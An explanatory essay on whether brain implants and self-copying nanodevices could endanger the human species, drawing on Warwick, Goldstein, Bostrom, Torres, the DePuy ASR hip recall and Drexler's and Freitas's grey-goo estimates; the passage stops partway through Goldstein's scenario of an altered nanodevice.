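# Could machine enhancement of the human body or brain threaten the human species?

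## What the argument says: machine parts, thinking parts and the human species

Surgeons have put manufactured parts into people for decades, including hip joints, heart valves, stents that hold arteries open, pacemakers and electrodes in the brain. Almost nobody thinks these parts endanger humanity. When a hip joint wears out, it fails in one person. A brain implant that selected its own actions would be different, because it would measure the wearer's brain and pursue some objective without the wearer approving each step. If millions of people carried one, the implants' actions could affect people who had never agreed to have one. Some writers argue that implants like this, or microscopic devices that copy themselves inside the body, could threaten the human species as a whole, and that nobody could reverse the change.

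The writing on this question is scattered. Alan Goldstein, a biomaterials scientist, made the case about nanotechnology (engineering with parts measured in billionths of a metre) in two long essays for Salon, *Invasion of the high-tech body snatchers* (2003) and *I, Nanobot* (2006). Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist who has carried electrodes in his own arm, made the case about computers in *Homo Technologicus* (2016). Philosophers who study human extinction have developed much of the vocabulary needed to discuss the question, usually while writing about other causes of extinction. Writers use "enhancement", "passive" and "extinction" in different senses, so these terms need some care.

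### Enhancement and therapy

Machine enhancement means putting a manufactured part into a person, or attaching one to them, to raise some ability above the normal human range. Therapy means using such a part to restore a lost ability. A new hip for someone with arthritis is therapy, while an implant that lets a healthy man sense distance by ultrasound is enhancement.

The same device can be used for therapy or enhancement. Warwick describes both uses of the Utah Array, a brain-computer interface. Such an interface reads signals from the brain into a computer, sends signals into the brain, or both. The array is a plate four millimetres square with 100 silicon spikes, each 1.5 millimetres long and tipped with a platinum electrode. With the array in the motor cortex, a severely paralysed person moved a cursor on a screen by neural signals. Later work extended this to a robot arm, with which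 the user could manage some rudimentary self-feeding. In 2002 surgeons put the same kind of array into the median nerve of Warwick himself, who was healthy. He then controlled a robot hand over the internet between the United States and Britain, exchanged telegraphic signals between his nervous system and his wife's, and took in information from an ultrasonic sensor.

He had no medical need for any of this, but he points out that each of these functions could also serve as treatment. An ultrasonic sense, for example, might help a blind person get about. So whether a device counts as treatment or enhancement depends on the condition of the person who receives it, not on its function.

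It can be hard to tell repair from enhancement. Erden, in *ICT Implants, nanotechnology, and some reasons for caution*, discusses a proposed artificial hippocampus, a chip meant to replace the brain region that consolidates new memories and that Alzheimer's disease often damages early. Erden asks whether a chip that formed more accurate memories than the patient ever had would be a repair or an enhancement, and whether more accurate memory would be an improvement at all.

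Goldstein goes further and claims that bioengineering has "no border between life-saving and life-enhancing technology". His example is the stent, which began as a bare metal tube. Engineers then added a drug coating to stop tissue from growing back over it. Goldstein expected later versions to carry proteins that prompt the artery to grow a new lining, and versions after that to dissolve once the lining had grown, leaving that stretch of artery in better condition than the rest. Nobody in this sequence decides to enhance anyone, and he argues that patients would ask for each step, since few people would refuse a replacement heart just because it pumped better than the original.

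This is persuasive as a description of how engineers work, but less persuasive as a claim that nobody can draw a line, because legislators have drawn one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a product's legal status as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, so a manufacturer can change that status by changing the label. The rules also cover certain listed products with no medical purpose, and a device with both medical and non-medical purposes must meet both sets of requirements.

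The danger to the species may depend on what a device does once it is in place rather than on its purpose. A cancer treatment that copied itself and spread from patient to patient would still be therapy, but that would not make it any safer. The word "passive" is a problem when describing what a device does.

### Two meanings of "passive"

Regulators sort devices by power source. In European Union law, an "active device" depends on "a source of energy other than that generated by the human body" or by gravity, and works by converting that energy or changing its density. Software also counts as active. Australia's regulator, the TGA, applies nearly the same test. Devices that don't meet it, such as artificial hip joints and plain metal stents, are passive in this sense.

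In the argument about the species, devices are classified by behaviour. A device counts as passive if it makes no decisions, does not copy itself and does not change its own function.

The two classifications often give different results. A fixed-rate pacemaker is legally an active device because it runs on a battery, but it only sends the same pulse at the same interval. Goldstein remarks that a pacemaker does not "know" that its target cells exist. It sends the signal whether or not anything receives it, and the heart's own pacemaker cells respond. Its behaviour is therefore close to passive. Unlike a hip joint, it drives an organ, and a fault in it could kill the wearer, but not anyone else.

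A closed-loop device, which measures the body and adjusts its output in response, is a little less like the hip joint. Warwick describes work on a stimulator for Parkinson's disease that predicts the onset of tremor and fires only when needed. The device controls only the timing of its action, because its designers have already decided what it does and why. An autonomous device would select its own actions in pursuit of an objective, without the wearer approving each one. All three of these powered devices fall into the same legal class.

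The mismatch also runs the other way. Goldstein imagines nanodevices that run on the wearer's own blood sugar and can copy themselves. Such a thing would need no power from outside the body, so it could arguably fall outside the legal definition of an active device, although by behaviour it would be about as far from passive as a device can get. (Engineers add a further usage. A lecture page from Lancaster University calls an identification chip under the skin "passive" because it has no battery and wakes only when it passes a reader.)

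The safety record of "active implants" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. It shows that powered devices can work inside people for years, but most of the devices it covers choose little or nothing, and the argument is about devices that choose more.

### Warwick's four cases

Warwick sorts technology by where it sits and what it is for.

| Case | Where the technology sits | Purpose | Examples |
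|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside the body | Any | Glasses, a blind man's cane, a phone, a night sight |
| 2 | Inside the body, outside the nervous system | Therapy or enhancement | Hip joint, pacemaker, identification chip, fingertip magnet |
| 3 | Connected to the brain or nervous system | Therapy | Stimulator for Parkinson's disease, electrode array for paralysis |
| 4 | Connected to the brain or nervous system | Enhancement beyond the human norm | The array in Warwick's own arm |

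He thinks only case 4 produces something other than an ordinary human being. He calls the result *Homo technologicus* and treats it as a new species, meaning a human and a machine whose joined nervous system performs well beyond what people can normally do. He is not using "species" in the biologist's sense, since his account does not depend on who can breed with whom.

Warwick draws the line there because of how machine parts affect the mind. A part in the hip or under the skin may change what a person can do, he argues, but it leaves their consciousness and perception as they were, apart from the slow adjustment that any brain makes to its surroundings. He still counts Neil Harbisson as *Homo sapiens*, for example. Harbisson, who is colour blind, has a camera attached to his skull that turns colours into vibrations, and later software let him perceive up to 360 hues. Warwick argues that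 a direct link to the nervous system is different because it affects what the person is, and because a computer on a network can compromise their autonomy. He exempts therapy but not enhancement, because a mind that is partly machine and well above the human norm may develop its own values, and he predicts that people with such minds would treat everyone else badly.

The line is less clear than it looks in the table, because ultrasonic sensing falls on both sides of it. In one set of experiments, people with a magnet in a fingertip felt the distance of objects as pulses (case 2). Warwick received ultrasonic information through electrodes in a nerve (case 4). The added sense is much the same and only the route differs, but under his scheme the people with magnets remain *Homo sapiens* while he is a candidate for a new species.

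The point about networks is not specific to case 4 either. Warwick notes that the computer monitoring a Parkinson's patient's brain can be far from the patient. He says that therapeutic use raises no issue "under normal circumstances", but doesn't explain why a remote computer would compromise a healthy volunteer's autonomy but not a patient's. He also says that new software could be enough to turn case 3 into case 4, and gives the example of a stimulator for depression that someone extends to produce good feelings in some circumstances and bad ones in others. That looks more like a way to control the wearer than an enhancement, and it would be just as worrying in someone with average abilities.

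The claim about values is therefore the only reason that applies specifically to enhancement. It is a prediction, and none of the trials from 2002 that Warwick describes tested it.

### Three ways to harm a species

A threat to "the human species" could mean any of three things. Humans could die out and leave no successor. They could disappear while something descended from them, or built by them, carries on. Or they could survive, in whatever numbers, but permanently lose control over their future.

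*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its chance of a desirable future. Human extinction with no successor qualifies, as does a permanent loss of control that ruins what humanity could have become, even if nobody dies.

Whether replacement would be a catastrophe depends partly on how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. If people changed themselves so far that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, he writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and might be very desirable, depending on what they changed into. He suggests that permanently preventing such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts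 of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers a similar widening, from the human species to intelligent and sentient life. Anyone who accepts this approach has to consider what the successors would be like before concluding that enhancement would be a disaster because it would end *Homo sapiens*.

In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* ceases to exist forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have. Replacement by enhanced descendants would therefore be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Whether it was also normative extinction would depend on what the descendants had lost and who was judging. Loss of control is not extinction in any of these senses, which is a good reason to treat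 it separately.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. The distinction matters more for enhancement than for most other supposed causes of extinction. A plague or a war would be terrible while it happened, but Goldstein expects humans to go extinct in a mood of "supreme exaltation", having welcomed each improvement. If he is right, the process might hurt nobody, and anything bad about the outcome would have to come from humans no longer existing.

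Goldstein and Warwick fear different harms, and Goldstein describes more than one. In his 2003 essay, he fears that a successor he calls *Homo technicus* will replace *Homo sapiens*. In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, he describes a hybrid device that could wipe humans out. Asked whether artificial life is an existential threat, he answers that this depends on whether one thinks it essential that carbon-based life be the only life on the planet. In Warwick's account, unenhanced humans survive at first but have no say in what happens, so his fear begins as loss of control.

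An early reply to Goldstein in Reason (2005) addressed this ambiguity. It agreed that a product should be regulated if it turned out to be toxic or dangerously infectious, but argued that some people were more uneasy about a change in human nature than about safety. That is a fair description of the worry about replacement, which toxicology cannot resolve, but not of the worry about a device that kills people.

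### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A passive part can harm only the person who wears it.
2. A part that copies itself, or that chooses its own actions, can harm other people as well.
3. That harm can reach the whole species, as extinction, replacement or lasting loss of control.
4. Once it has done so, nobody can undo it.

If all four hold, some forms of machine enhancement could threaten humanity in a way that artificial hips never did. No single text appears to state all four. The argument combines claims from several authors, chiefly Goldstein on nanotechnology and Warwick on computers, and neither would necessarily accept all of it. They are also not equally reliable on every point. *How much should we worry about bionanotechnology?*, a post on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, agreed with Goldstein that the field raises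 serious ethical issues but said that quite a lot of his article "is just wrong".

Premise 2 combines two largely unrelated dangers, devices that copy themselves and devices that think. A device can copy itself without thinking, and Goldstein says explicitly that his living materials would need only chemistry, not a computer or human-like logic. Thinking devices need not copy themselves either, since a factory can make as many as people will buy. So evidence for one danger doesn't support the other, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. Devices that change inside the body belong mostly with the copying danger. A device that changes but stays where it is harms its wearer, and it endangers other people if the change lets it spread.

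Warwick's case (case 4) fits the premise awkwardly because the enhanced person, brain and computer together, does the choosing, and no implant has to act on its own. "A part that chooses" therefore covers both an implant that acts without its wearer's approval and a wearer who uses the implant to act against everyone else. Judging the implant would involve examining its engineering, but judging the wearer would require some knowledge of how people behave when they gain a large advantage over others.

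Premise 4 adds nothing in the case of extinction, which is permanent by definition, but it matters in the other two cases. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom says that even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade would be an endurable disaster, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover. A loss of control that people could reverse would belong in the same category. "Irreversible" here means that undoing a change would take more than people could or would give, so any claim of irreversibility has to specify the change. Taking out one person's implant is a different task from ending a whole population's dependence on implants. The two main authors also see different obstacles to reversal. Goldstein thinks people may have very little control over how hybrid devices evolve, so that they could not reverse the change if they tried. Warwick finds it hard to imagine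 that enhanced people would give up their powers voluntarily, so that those able to reverse the change would not want to.

The conclusion would follow from the other three premises without premise 1, but premise 1 answers the most obvious objection, that people have carried implants for decades and the species is fine. If passive parts can harm only their wearers, we would expect those decades to pass without harm to the species, whatever the risk from parts that copy or choose. Neither Goldstein nor Warwick argues for this premise at any length, and both more or less take the harmlessness of hip joints and pacemakers for granted.

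## Why parts that neither decide nor copy themselves are held to be harmless

Artificial parts like hip joints can plausibly hurt only the people who have them, because the parts don't multiply, make decisions or receive instructions from outside the body, and children don't inherit them.

### How the harm stays with the wearer

If a part can't copy itself, there are only as many as people make. If a factory puts the same flaw into ten thousand hip joints, at most ten thousand joints will fail because of it. An infection can keep spreading because each case can cause another. A manufacturer can also stop selling a bad joint, and once hospitals have returned their stock, no new patients are at risk.

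A part that can't make decisions has no objective that would lead it to hurt anyone, and it won't act to prevent a surgeon from replacing it. It could still hurt a bystander by accident, for instance if a driver's artificial hip fails while they are driving.

Artificial joints wear out at different times, depending on each patient's build, activity and luck. But if a part takes outside instructions, a single bad message could reach every copy of it on the same day.

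Someone with two steel hips has children with ordinary hips, so every generation is born without artificial joints. If surgeons stopped fitting them tomorrow, hardly anyone alive a century from now would have one, even if nobody had one removed.

These features limit the harm to the people who carry the part, but they don't guarantee that the carriers are a small share of humanity. If everyone received a plain plastic implant in childhood and it made them all infertile ten years later, the implant would have all four features and could still end the species. So whether the species is safe also depends on how many people carry the same part, and on whether the harm shows up before everybody has one.

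### Joints, lenses, stents and chips

Artificial joints are common among older people. About 800,000 Dutch people had at least one at the end of 2022, according to *How many people in the Netherlands live with a hip, knee, or shoulder replacement?* That was one in 12 of those aged 40 or over, and about one in three of those aged 80 or over. In Britain, the National Joint Registry has recorded more than 4.5 million joint operations since April 2003, according to HQIP's *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025*, though many patients have had more than one. These joints come in many makes, and most recipients are past the age of having children, so even a joint that somehow caused infertility would have little effect on the size of the next generation.

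The plastic lens that replaces a clouded one in cataract surgery has the same four features. Goldstein's 2003 Salon essay repeats a story that traces one lens material to the Second World War, when flight surgeons noticed that fragments of a clear plastic blown into bomber gunners' bodies caused little or no inflammation. Engineers valued the plastic because the body barely reacted to it. A bare metal stent also does nothing except hold an artery open.

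Identification chips are a partial exception. According to *Homo Technologicus*, the chip that Warwick had put in his arm in 1998 let him open doors and switch on lights as he walked through his building. The chip responds to outside signals, but the building's computer decides whether the door opens. If that computer fails, everyone with a chip could be locked out at once, just as they would be with plastic cards. Few people have such chips, however. Warwick mentions reports from January 2015 of several hundred office workers in Sweden with them.

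### A hip that failed

A part can be harmless to the species and still do a lot of harm to the person who has it. In 2003, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy Orthopaedics introduced the ASR (Articular Surface Replacement), an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. Manufacturers had developed metal-on-metal hips partly for younger, more active patients, who were likely to outlive a conventional joint. One version of the ASR resurfaced the top of the thigh bone, and the other replaced the whole hip. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 patients had received one by August 2010.

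The two surfaces of metal-on-metal hip implants wore against each other and shed tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes tissue damage around failed hips and reports of hearing loss, dizziness, cognitive decline and heart muscle disease. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, blood tests showed that a hip might be failing even in a patient who felt no pain.

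A surgeon who sees two or three failed hips can't easily tell a bad design from bad luck or poor technique, and DePuy first responded to failures of its ASR hip by advising surgeons to change how they implanted it. The evidence against the ASR came from national registries, which record each new hip and each repeat operation, or "revision", so they can compare makes. Australia's registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and 2008. In 2009 the registry for England and Wales reported that 7.5% of ASR hips had needed revision within three years. The British benchmark was 10% at ten years, or roughly 1% a year.

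DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia and New Zealand in 2009 but went on selling it elsewhere. Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2010), published advice in May 2010 on following up patients and positioning the device. DePuy recalled it worldwide on 26 August 2010, citing new British figures showing that about 12% of the resurfacing version and 13% of the total hip had needed revision within five years (DePuy Orthopaedics, 2010). The company said most of the operations had been successful, and as of 2014 it had not accepted that the hip was defective.

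The rates went on rising after the recall. The table gives estimates from the National Joint Registry's *NJR 20th Annual Report 2023* (2023).

| Hip | Operations | Median age | Revised by 5 years | Revised by 10 years | Revised by 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR resurfacing | 2,963 | 55 | 13.2% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| Birmingham resurfacing, also metal on metal | 24,218 | 55 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
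| ASR cup on a Corail stem, metal on metal | 2,797 | 61 | 23.4% | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| Pinnacle cup on a Corail stem, metal on metal | 11,956 | 67 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Pinnacle cup on a Corail stem, metal on plastic | 74,553 | 71 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

Age can't explain the ASR's record. Younger patients are harder on their hips, but Birmingham patients had the same median age and about a third as many revisions. The last two rows suggest that metal on metal was a problem in itself, since hips with the same brand of cup and stem needed revision about four times as often with a metal bearing as with a plastic one. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because surgeons chose which patients got which hip, but the gap is large.

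The ASR hip supports the argument that such parts don't threaten the species, but it also shows that they can harm individual patients. The hip had all four confining features, and no failure spread from one patient to another. Once the last hospital had returned its stock, the number of people at risk stopped growing, though those who already had the hip still needed yearly checks and, in many cases, a second operation. If the device had copied itself, a recall would have stopped production at the factory but not the spread.

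On the other hand, a single design, the ASR hip implant, harmed thousands of people in several countries, and it was recalled about three years after the first registry warning. Registries caught the problem while the ASR was still one of many makes. A fault that took longer to appear, in a more widely used part, would have affected more people before anyone noticed.

### When inert matter is very small

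The ASR's metal did most of its damage as debris. The body can tolerate an alloy as a solid lump, yet the same alloy can inflame tissue as fine particles, partly because the particles have more surface area. A cube of metal one centimetre across has a surface of six square centimetres. Cut into cubes ten nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), the same metal has a surface of 600 square metres, a million times as much. Chemical reactions between a solid and the body take place at the surface, so the smaller pieces can react far more.

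*Nanotechnology Risk Governance* (Roco and Renn, 2018) summarises several studies of how nanosized material can harm the body. Large doses can inflame cells and organs even when the material itself is not toxic. Some particles can enter the liver, and some can travel along nerve fibres into the brain. Particles may also combine with iron or other metals and become more toxic.

Shape may matter as well as size. Erden compares long nanofibres with asbestos, whose fibres have killed a great many people although they neither copy themselves nor decide anything. The comparison is relevant to brain implants because engineers have proposed using carbon nanotubes, which are also long and thin, to connect electronics to nerve cells. It is a reason to test such implants, not evidence that they are dangerous. The finding about inflammation is also limited, since it concerns large doses, and an implant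 with nanotubes fixed firmly in place might release very few.

The first premise is too strong as stated. A hip joint stays in its owner, but small particles can reach people who never agreed to have an implant. Roco and Renn point out that people could take in nanomaterials through the mouth, skin or lungs during production, transport or disposal. Particles could also persist in the environment and carry pollutants up the food chain. Erden raises the open question of whether nanomaterials might cause DNA damage that children would inherit without inheriting the part, but cites no case of it.

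A more defensible premise is that the harm from passive matter depends on how much of it people make and how widely they spread it. This still limits the harm, because a gram of nanotubes thrown into a river will spread out but never become two grams. However, it is a weaker limit than restricting harm to the wearer, and asbestos shows that passive matter can still do a great deal of harm within it.

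### Passive and active nanostructures

Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, and Mihail Roco, of the US National Science Foundation, also use the word "passive", but they define it differently. In *Nanotechnology and the Need for Risk Governance* (2006), they call a nanostructure passive if its structure and function stay steady, or nearly so, while it is in use, and active if its state changes as it works. A joint replacement made of nanostructured material is passive, while a drug-delivery particle is active because its shape and chemical composition change during delivery.

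They describe four overlapping generations of products: passive structures, active structures, systems of many nanodevices working together, and systems in which each molecule is a designed part with its own function. Self-replication appears only in the fourth generation, as an example of a potentially high-risk product.

The division is meant to match the method of control to the problem. With passive nanostructures, regulators mostly need to know how toxic the material is and how much of it people are exposed to. With later generations, they also face products whose behaviour is hard to predict and disputes about whether society wants them. Renn and Roco never say that passive nanostructures are harmless. They list nanoparticles in cosmetics and food among the potentially high-risk products of the first generation, because companies make them in bulk and many people come into contact with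 them.

A device can be "active" in their sense without being anywhere near able to decide or copy itself. A drug particle that dissolves on schedule is active, but, like an aspirin tablet, it makes no decisions.

### Goldstein's stent

Goldstein's series of stents crosses Renn and Roco's line early. The series begins before any implant, when doctors opened a blocked artery by inflating a balloon inside it, and the artery often narrowed again. The bare stent partly solved this problem. It is a slotted metal cylinder that expands with the balloon and stays open after the doctor withdraws the balloon. But pressing metal into the artery wall injures cells, and the healing tissue can block the artery again.

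The drug coating addressed that problem, and US regulators had approved a coated stent shortly before Goldstein wrote. The coating changes as it works, so at the nanoscale Renn and Roco would call it active, but its designers decided in advance what it releases. The same is true of the next version Goldstein expected, which would release several drugs in a timed sequence.

The stent with proteins on its surface is a bigger change than the drug coating, because the proteins would signal to neighbouring cells. The stent itself doesn't multiply, but it works by making those cells multiply, so a mistake could grow. Goldstein expected that after a dozen product generations, the stent would be replaced by stem cells injected into the blood, which would find damaged vessels, attach to them and repair them.

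Only that last step lacks one of the four confining features, because stem cells can divide. A fault such as a tumour would still ordinarily stay in the patient, since the cells don't pass to other people or to the patient's children. Nothing in the series pursues its own objective or receives commands from outside. Goldstein's argument that the stent leads to a new species, *Homo technicus*, also relies on a prediction that engineers will erase the border between living and nonliving materials, "maybe not this century, but most ...".

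His First Law of Biomimetics, which holds that no border separates life-saving from life-enhancing technology, doesn't fill this gap. A stent that leaves an artery better than new is no more dangerous to other people than one that only props it open. He also says that there is "no theoretical difference between a dental implant and a mental implant", except that engineers know how a tooth works. That may be true of the chemistry, but a faulty brain implant might change how its owner treats other people, which a faulty tooth can't do.

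The series blurs the line between passive parts and the rest but does not remove it. Small steps can add up to a large difference, and one can still ask whether any device in the series copies itself, makes decisions, takes instructions or is passed on to children.

In practice the blurring could still cause trouble, because regulators don't always ask such questions. The ASR reached the European market under a rule of "substantial equivalence", which allowed fast approval for an implant similar to one already on sale, but it proved much worse than other hip implants of its type. If regulators compared each new stent only with the one before it, they might approve every step from the metal tube to the stem cells without deciding whether to allow implants that multiply.

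## Nanodevices that could copy themselves or change inside the body

The amount of passive matter people manufacture limits the harm it can do, but a device that copied itself could multiply beyond the amount people had made. Nobody has built a self-copying machine that could feed itself outside a laboratory. Since the 1980s, engineers have been calculating what one could do, and their figures show both why the idea alarmed people and what problems it faces.

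### Thirty-six doublings

Eric Drexler, the American engineer who made nanotechnology famous, described a self-copying machine in *Engines of Creation* (1986; passage reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). It would be smaller than a cell and have robot arms that put atoms in place singly or in groups, a tape of instructions, a tape reader and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

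Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. If only the original machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones by the end. But the copies make copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after 36 doublings it is

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion. They would still weigh only a milligram or two. Drexler adds that they would weigh a ton in less than a day, which is also right, since the 29 or so further doublings take only about eight hours.

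All this happens in a bottle of chemicals. Drexler says the machine would need materials, energy and instructions, and another passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes similar machines in "a special chemical bath", where copying stops once the chemicals run out. The frightening scenario is a machine that can copy itself outside the bottle, using whatever it finds. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which people came to call "grey goo".

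### Raw material, energy and heat

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out how fast it could happen. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts from a smaller machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds. With no obstacles, the mass of the population grows as

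M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) and τ is the copying time. Freitas puts all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon. On this formula, the descendants of one machine would have used all that carbon after 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it started work, the population would double every 100 seconds instead, and the job would take about three hours.

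He then adds obstacles, including the time the machines would need to travel. If they drifted on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than a planned attack.

Nanodevices also need the right elements to copy themselves. The designs that Freitas examined contain up to 8% sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2%, so a machine might take up to 41 times as long to make each copy while it collected enough sulphur. This limit is fairly weak, because a designer might find a recipe closer to the composition of living tissue.

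Energy is a harder limit to overcome. Freitas assumes that assembling a kilogram of machines takes about 100 megajoules. Wood contains 19 megajoules per kilogram, so machines fueled by wood would have to burn more than five kilograms of it for every kilogram they built. He thinks the energy in living things might run out before all their carbon had been turned into machines.

The energy ends up mostly as heat, and Freitas regards heat as a tighter limit on speed. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. If the surface is to stay at or below a temperature T, the last doubling of the population must take at least

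t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat the last doubling gives off, R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well the surface radiates (Freitas uses 0.97), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant and P is the heat arriving from the sun. The denominator is the extra heat the planet can get rid of each second. Freitas's results depend heavily on how efficient the machines are.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling, at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling, at 0.1 MJ per kg |
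|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming in his simplified model) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C, where water boils | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

His main estimate, in the top row, is that machines that warmed the Earth by only 4°C, which he thought people would notice at once, would need about 20 months to finish. But by his own rule of thumb, the heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, so the total should be nearer three years. If the machines warmed the surface to 27°C, heat would start to limit them when they had converted only 0.001% of living matter, and they would need about seven more months to finish.

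The right-hand column is much less comforting. Drexler has claimed that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram is possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas doubted that early machines would do much better than plants, which have had a very long time to evolve and still use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon. That seems a sensible guess about engineering, but no law of physics guarantees it.

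Early warning also helps only if people can respond. Freitas proposed fleets of defensive nanorobots, which don't exist either. According to Freitas and Merkle, the computer scientist Bill Joy found such a shield so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it.

### One body instead of a planet

These limits protect a person much less than they protect forests. Drexler's 69 billion machines would weigh about 1.5 milligrams. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building them would take about 150 joules, the energy in a hundredth of a gram of sugar and roughly what a resting adult uses in two seconds. If everyone alive carried that many machines, they would weigh about 12 tonnes in total, and no satellite would detect their heat.

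For implants, infection is a better comparison than grey goo. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that live on a single uniform, energy-rich material that also carries them around. His example was tyre rubber and road tar, but blood fits the description quite well. To deal with machines loose in a body, he proposed about 100 billion monitoring nanodevices, which would together take up a tenth of a cubic centimetre and inspect every cell once a day. Protecting the whole population this way would require everyone to carry nanodevices.

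Building such an infection would still be very difficult. Freitas and Merkle quote a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the effects of molecular manufacturing, of five abilities that a free-living replicator would have to combine in one tiny package:

- mobility, to get from place to place
- a shell, to keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them
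- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients
- fabrication, to turn those ingredients into new machines

The group concluded that nobody could produce all this by accident, though someone might do it deliberately. A body would make some of it easier, since blood would carry the machine, skin would block ultraviolet light, and sugar would already be available. The machine would still need its blueprints and a way to build from the materials it found, and it would have to survive the immune system. To threaten more than one person, it would also have to spread from one body to another.

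### Joy's warning and Drexler's factories

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, had brought the danger to a much wider public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanodevices share a danger that older weapons lack: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". He had spent years working on computer networks. Runaway copying there is a nuisance that at worst brings down a machine or a network, but in the physical world it could do far more damage. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information, but he feared that knowledge alone might let a small group release a replicator. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Joy proposed that people "relinquish" these technologies,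 and the campaign group ETC went on to call for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

Joy's timetable was wrong. He had come to doubt that nanotechnology would work soon, until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He then thought the breakthrough to Drexler's machines would quite likely come within 20 years. More than 25 years later, nobody has built one. His inference was also weak, because a machine that builds switches is much harder to make than a molecule that works as a switch, and a machine that builds itself is harder still. However, his point about copying doesn't depend on the timetable.

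By 2004 Drexler was arguing that manufacturers had no use for free-living replicators. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) summarises a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They proposed desktop factories, in which fixed machines make tiny parts and join them into larger ones. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as an unscrewed light bulb. They thought governments could and should ban anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They were more worried about weapons, which would be easier to build and would attract more money.

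If this is right, there is no commercial motive to build grey goo. That matters because most dangerous products reach the public when someone wants to sell them. But people could have other motives. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology pointed to those who release computer viruses for the challenge, and Freitas and Merkle concede that someone might build a replicator even if it is undesirable and unnecessary.

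Medical devices have even less need to copy themselves. In *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA*, Freitas (2003) sets a rule that they should never do so inside the body. A factory can make as many as a patient needs, and a device without the machinery to copy itself will be smaller and simpler and will work better. He also thought the US Food and Drug Administration was unlikely to approve a non-biological device that could copy itself, mutate or evolve inside a patient.

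For replicators used in manufacturing, guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft suggest further safeguards. A replicator could be made to depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on a signal broadcast from outside. Its instructions could be encrypted so that any copying error would scramble them, which would prevent it from evolving. The artificial "bacteria" that Drexler warned about would lack the first safeguard, because they could live on whatever they came across.

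A government could therefore enforce the rule fairly easily on honest manufacturers, who would lose little by obeying it. But the rule would not stop a device from acquiring the ability later, which Goldstein thought might happen.

### Goldstein's route

Goldstein's 2006 essay in Salon begins with devices that aren't built to copy themselves. He argues that engineers will build hybrids of biological and synthetic parts rather than tiny metal robots, because a device that has to recognise a cancer cell must exchange chemical signals with the body. But if the device can change the body, nobody can be sure that the body won't also alter the device.

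His story begins with engineers planning devices powered by glucose, the sugar in blood. Such a device might keep working for as long as the patient lived.

Suppose that doctors inject billions of these devices to target a tumour. Each carries an antibody, a protein that binds to one kind of molecule, to hold it to the tumour cells. In one device, chemical damage or a reaction with the patient's own antibodies alters the attached antibody so that it binds to a different kind of cell. That device might stay in the body for life, as the Epstein-Barr virus does. If the new target were an egg or sperm cell, the device could pass to a child. Goldstein would count anything that crossed even one generation in this way as a non-biological form of life.

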